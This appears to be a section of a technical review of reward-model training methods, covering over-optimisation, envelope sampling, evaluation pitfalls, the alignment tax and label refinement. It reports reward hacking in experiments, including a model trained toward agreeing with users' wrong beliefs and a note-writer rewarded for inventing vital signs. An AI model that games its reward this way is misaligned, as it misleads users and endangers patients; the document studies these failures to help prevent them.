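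The share of comparisons that a reward model gets right is a better guide to its value for filtering than for methods that use the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Exponential weighting can have a similar problem when the gaps are small. Scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would rank responses A to D correctly, but at β = 1 each response would get a weight of about 0.25.

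### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the real quality of the responses has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human judgements. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of the responses and used that model to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, then used each one either to pick the best of n responses or to train a policy with PPO.

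Under both methods, the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true score follows these curves:

Best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at n = 32 (about 2.5 nats), the gain would return to zero at about 10 nats, or n of about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

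PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when measured against the small reward model's score instead of KL divergence. PPO at first needed a larger rise in that score to match best-of-n's true gain, but eventually reached a higher peak. These results give no reason to think selecting responses avoids over-optimisation. A KL penalty did not help PPO. It had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

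Random noise explains part of the gap between the two scores. If noise accounts for half the variance in the scores, a response that scores two points above average is only about one point better than average. But if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, stronger selection still improves quality, but more slowly than the scores suggest. The eventual decline must therefore have another cause, such as responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

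More comparison data reduced the problem, but Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one by deriving two limits on the true gain. Suppose the quality of responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. A policy at a KL divergence of K from its starting point can then gain at most

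s · √(2K)

For best-of-four, with K at about 0.64, this is 1.13s, and a perfect reward model would achieve 1.03s. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to any one prompt, so the gain is also at most

s · √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

With 10,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the data limit is about 2.5s. Best-of-57 moves the policy far enough to reach this limit, so stronger selection could add nothing and might exploit the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 3.3s. A developer can't use the formula to choose n, because p is a theoretical quantity with no obvious way to measure it.

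Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest true gain each one could produce with n up to 8,192. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, while the square root of M explained only 80.3%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Exponential weighting of the same responses gave nearly identical fits, so softer weights also had diminishing returns. A developer would probably get smaller gains, because the team used the true scores to find each peak.

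Neither study trained a model on the selected responses, which is the step that defines RAFT. RAFT also repeats the selection for ten or more rounds against the same reward model, which increases the effect of any flaw in that model. In the one relevant comparison from the original RAFT experiment, human judges preferred the model trained with K = 32 to the one trained with K = 8 on 40 prompts and the reverse on 24, with 36 ties. Over-optimisation had apparently not set in at K = 32, although a difference of that size is only borderline evidence.

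### Rare errors that ordinary checks miss

One way to repair a reward model before training is to have experts check its scores on a sample of responses. A sample of the language model's ordinary output may miss the responses that cause trouble later. Suppose the language model gives a flattering wrong answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it one point above the right answer. At β = 0.25, exponential weighting multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 55, which raises its share from 1% to 36%. A sample of 20 ordinary responses has only an 18% chance of including it.

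Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound on the harm from such errors. It multiplies the judge's remaining error on the labelled sample by a coverage factor, which measures how much more likely a response can become after training than it was in the sample. In the example above, the wrong answer alone makes that factor at least 36. Their remedy, envelope sampling, looks for errors where training would lead:

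1. The developer trains a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. The copy generates responses, and a random filter accepts each one with a probability that is higher for rarer responses.
3. Experts label the accepted responses, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge.
4. The original model trains against the corrected judge.

The filter uses statistical rejection sampling to draw responses from a target distribution. This distribution gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability it could have under any plausible correction of the reward model. The method assumes that the reward model's errors are not too large, which a developer usually can't verify.

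In one test, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions by choosing between the correct answer and a wrong one that the user had said they believed. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels, the rate was still above 33% when the labels were on ordinary samples, but 2.1% when they were on envelope samples. Ordinary sampling needed more than 14,000 draws to find all 116 possible answers, while envelope sampling needed about 450.

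This test probably exaggerates the practical difference. Each label corrected the judge on only one answer, whereas a developer who noticed the pattern could rewrite the judge's instructions after a few examples. The team also calculated the exact effect of training instead of running the training.

A second test did involve training and a general correction. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger model scored the notes for completeness. The scoring model gave credit for vital signs even when the note's author had invented them. Another language model rewrote the scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the note-writing model then trained with DPO:

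| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected using ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

At a rate of 1.6%, a sample of eight ordinary notes has about a 12% chance of including at least one with three or more invented vital signs. Envelope sampling prevented the harm but hardly improved quality over the untrained model. The quality scores and labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians, so the experiment shows agreement with a stronger model, not clinical safety.

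### Reading the filtered data

Dong and colleagues argue, but did not test, that RAFT makes it easier to control reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws. Developers can inspect the filtered responses before the model learns to imitate them. They can also read the responses that PPO generates, but RAFT's smaller, cleaner training set is easier to review, and removing a bad example from it is simple.

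Inspection could catch faults that are frequent and easy to recognise, such as repeated phrases, needless apologies or obvious flattery. It is less likely to catch three other kinds of fault:

- A rare fault can escape a small sample. A reader who checked 100 of the kept responses would have a 37% chance of missing a fault that affected 1% of them.
- A plausible falsehood can look like a good answer. An invented blood pressure is obvious only to someone who compares the note with the conversation.
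- A bias in the selection may not be visible in any single response. A reader might find nothing wrong with A, and would have to compare it with B to see that the filter had chosen the longer answer over the better one.

Comparing the kept responses with the discarded ones would reveal more than reading the kept ones alone. If the kept responses were 30% longer on average, for example, the developer would know to check whether the extra length was useful.

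Filtered data should still reveal more reward-model errors than ordinary output, because filtering favours responses the reward model overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared envelope sampling with a similar idea, labelling samples from a model trained against the uncorrected judge. They found that envelope sampling's extra emphasis on rare responses was necessary when the judge overrated several bad responses by different amounts. Without it, the most overrated responses presumably crowd out the rest, and filtering could hide smaller errors in the same way.

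Dong and colleagues also suggest that RAFT resists noise and bias in the reward because it uses only the ranking of responses. But using only the ranking doesn't help when a bonus for flattery is large enough to place a flattering response above a better one.

### Training and testing on the same score

Many of these papers use the same reward model to train the language model and to measure the result. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that optimising against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, whether or not people would prefer the new responses. A higher score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not that alignment improved.

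In the clinical experiment, for example, the original judge's completeness score rose in both trained models, including the one whose notes had become worse. In the RAFT experiment, the trained model's average reward was 2.294, compared with 1.873 for the answers people had preferred in the dataset. The model's answers may have been better, or it may have learned to produce what the reward model overrates, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Other judges have sometimes disagreed with the training score. Human raters, for instance, ranked the versions of ReST differently from its reward model.

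The papers on the three main methods all include some independent evidence:

| Method | Judges other than the training reward model | Evidence on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Seven people and GPT-4, 100 prompts | No separate result |
| PLE | Five people and Claude, 50 prompts | Three sample answers, two of them refusals |
| VAR | GPT-4o, 396 prompts in each of three runs, plus general benchmarks | GPT-4o's judgements on one quarter of the prompts |

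VAR's evidence on harmful requests is the most detailed, and it is less favourable than the overall averages. The table splits the win rates (in percent) for the Llama models that had already been through RLHF:

| Model size | DPO, harmful requests | VAR, harmful requests | DPO, helpfulness | VAR, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 | 55.6 | 32.2 | 63.5 |
| 3 billion | 76.1 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 77.0 |
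| 8 billion | 42.4 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 77.7 |

VAR was well ahead on helpfulness at every model size, but DPO won more often on harmful requests at 3 billion parameters, a result that a single average would not show.

Before training began, Du and colleagues also found that the reward models they tried often scored responses in the HH-RLHF training set that people had rejected above the ones they had preferred. Such errors matter a great deal when scores determine weights. If the preferred response scores 0.5 and the rejected one 2.0, exponential weighting at β = 1 gives the rejected response 82% of the weight. They said the problem seriously undermined their method, so they trained on OffsetBias instead.

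Labelers often disagree, so some reversals are unavoidable. A reversed pair may have a bad score or a doubtful label. VAR avoided this problem by changing the dataset, but a developer with only ordinary preference data would still face it.

### Losing abilities the reward does not measure

Training can also damage abilities that the reward model doesn't measure, a loss called the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss under rejection sampling fine-tuning in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first taught OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then trained it in rounds on its best-scoring responses to HH-RLHF prompts. During training, they tested its common sense, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

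As the reward rose, performance on reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while performance on common-sense tasks improved at first and then declined. Imitating selected responses therefore did not protect the model from forgetting, even though no response had a negative weight. DPO caused less forgetting in these experiments.

The most effective remedy was to average the model's parameters from before and after alignment:

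(1 − α) · before + α · after

This gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and training with LoRA. Mixing old pretraining data into the training set also did worse on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much old data as alignment data. Averaging only the lowest third of the model's layers improved both the reward and the other abilities, so Lin and colleagues developed a version with a different α for each third. They applied it to two public models that other developers had trained with DPO:

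| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, though most gains were small. Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2 and say it does not reduce alignment performance. This is surprising, because by their formula the averaged model keeps only a fifth of the change that alignment made. In the experiments, they may have used α for the earlier model's share instead, so a developer should try several values, both low and high.

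The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's school mathematics score after training with VAR is a later example of the same tax.

### Using weak feedback to correct the data

If comparisons are unreliable, a developer can use them to improve the fine-tuning data instead of optimising the model against them. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, compared the two approaches. They simulated poor supervision by having a small language model write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons for a larger one. Their method, iterative label refinement, goes as follows:

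1. The trainer splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a separate model on each.
2. Each model writes new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. The weak supervisor compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. The trainer replaces existing answers that lost, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the comparisons in which the supervisor was most confident.
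5. A fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the revised dataset with plain SFT.

The supervisor has to be right only slightly more often than wrong. Suppose that each of 100 pairs contains an existing answer and a new one, that exactly one of the two is correct, and that the existing answer is correct in 50 pairs. A supervisor that chooses correctly 60% of the time keeps 30 of the existing correct answers and adds 30 new ones, so the number of correct answers rises from 50 to 60.

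The team tested four combinations of task and model size, covering school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Refinement did better than DPO in all four, which improved little on SFT and sometimes made the model worse. The gains were modest. Across both methods and all six rounds, mathematics accuracy stayed between about 35% and 39% for a 7-billion-parameter model and between about 66% and 72% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Replacing answers without comparisons lowered performance, so even the weak feedback was useful.

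DPO had difficulty because of conflicting demands on β, which controls how close the model stays to the SFT model. A small β worked best when the comparisons were perfect. When they were unreliable, a small β led to over-optimisation, but a large β prevented the model from unlearning the errors in its demonstrations. Refinement avoids this conflict because each round starts again from the pretrained model.

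Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with paid workers, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained the machine-learning term "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and another later replaced that answer with the model's correct one. Over two rounds, refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. The results resembled those from the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still recognise the better answer in a hurry. The study therefore provides little evidence about tasks on which people can't tell good answers from bad.

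Refinement resembles RAFT in that both use SFT on answers that won a comparison. But RAFT keeps training the same model and replaces its whole training set each round, so it may be less robust to bad feedback. Ye and colleagues did not test RAFT or PPO.
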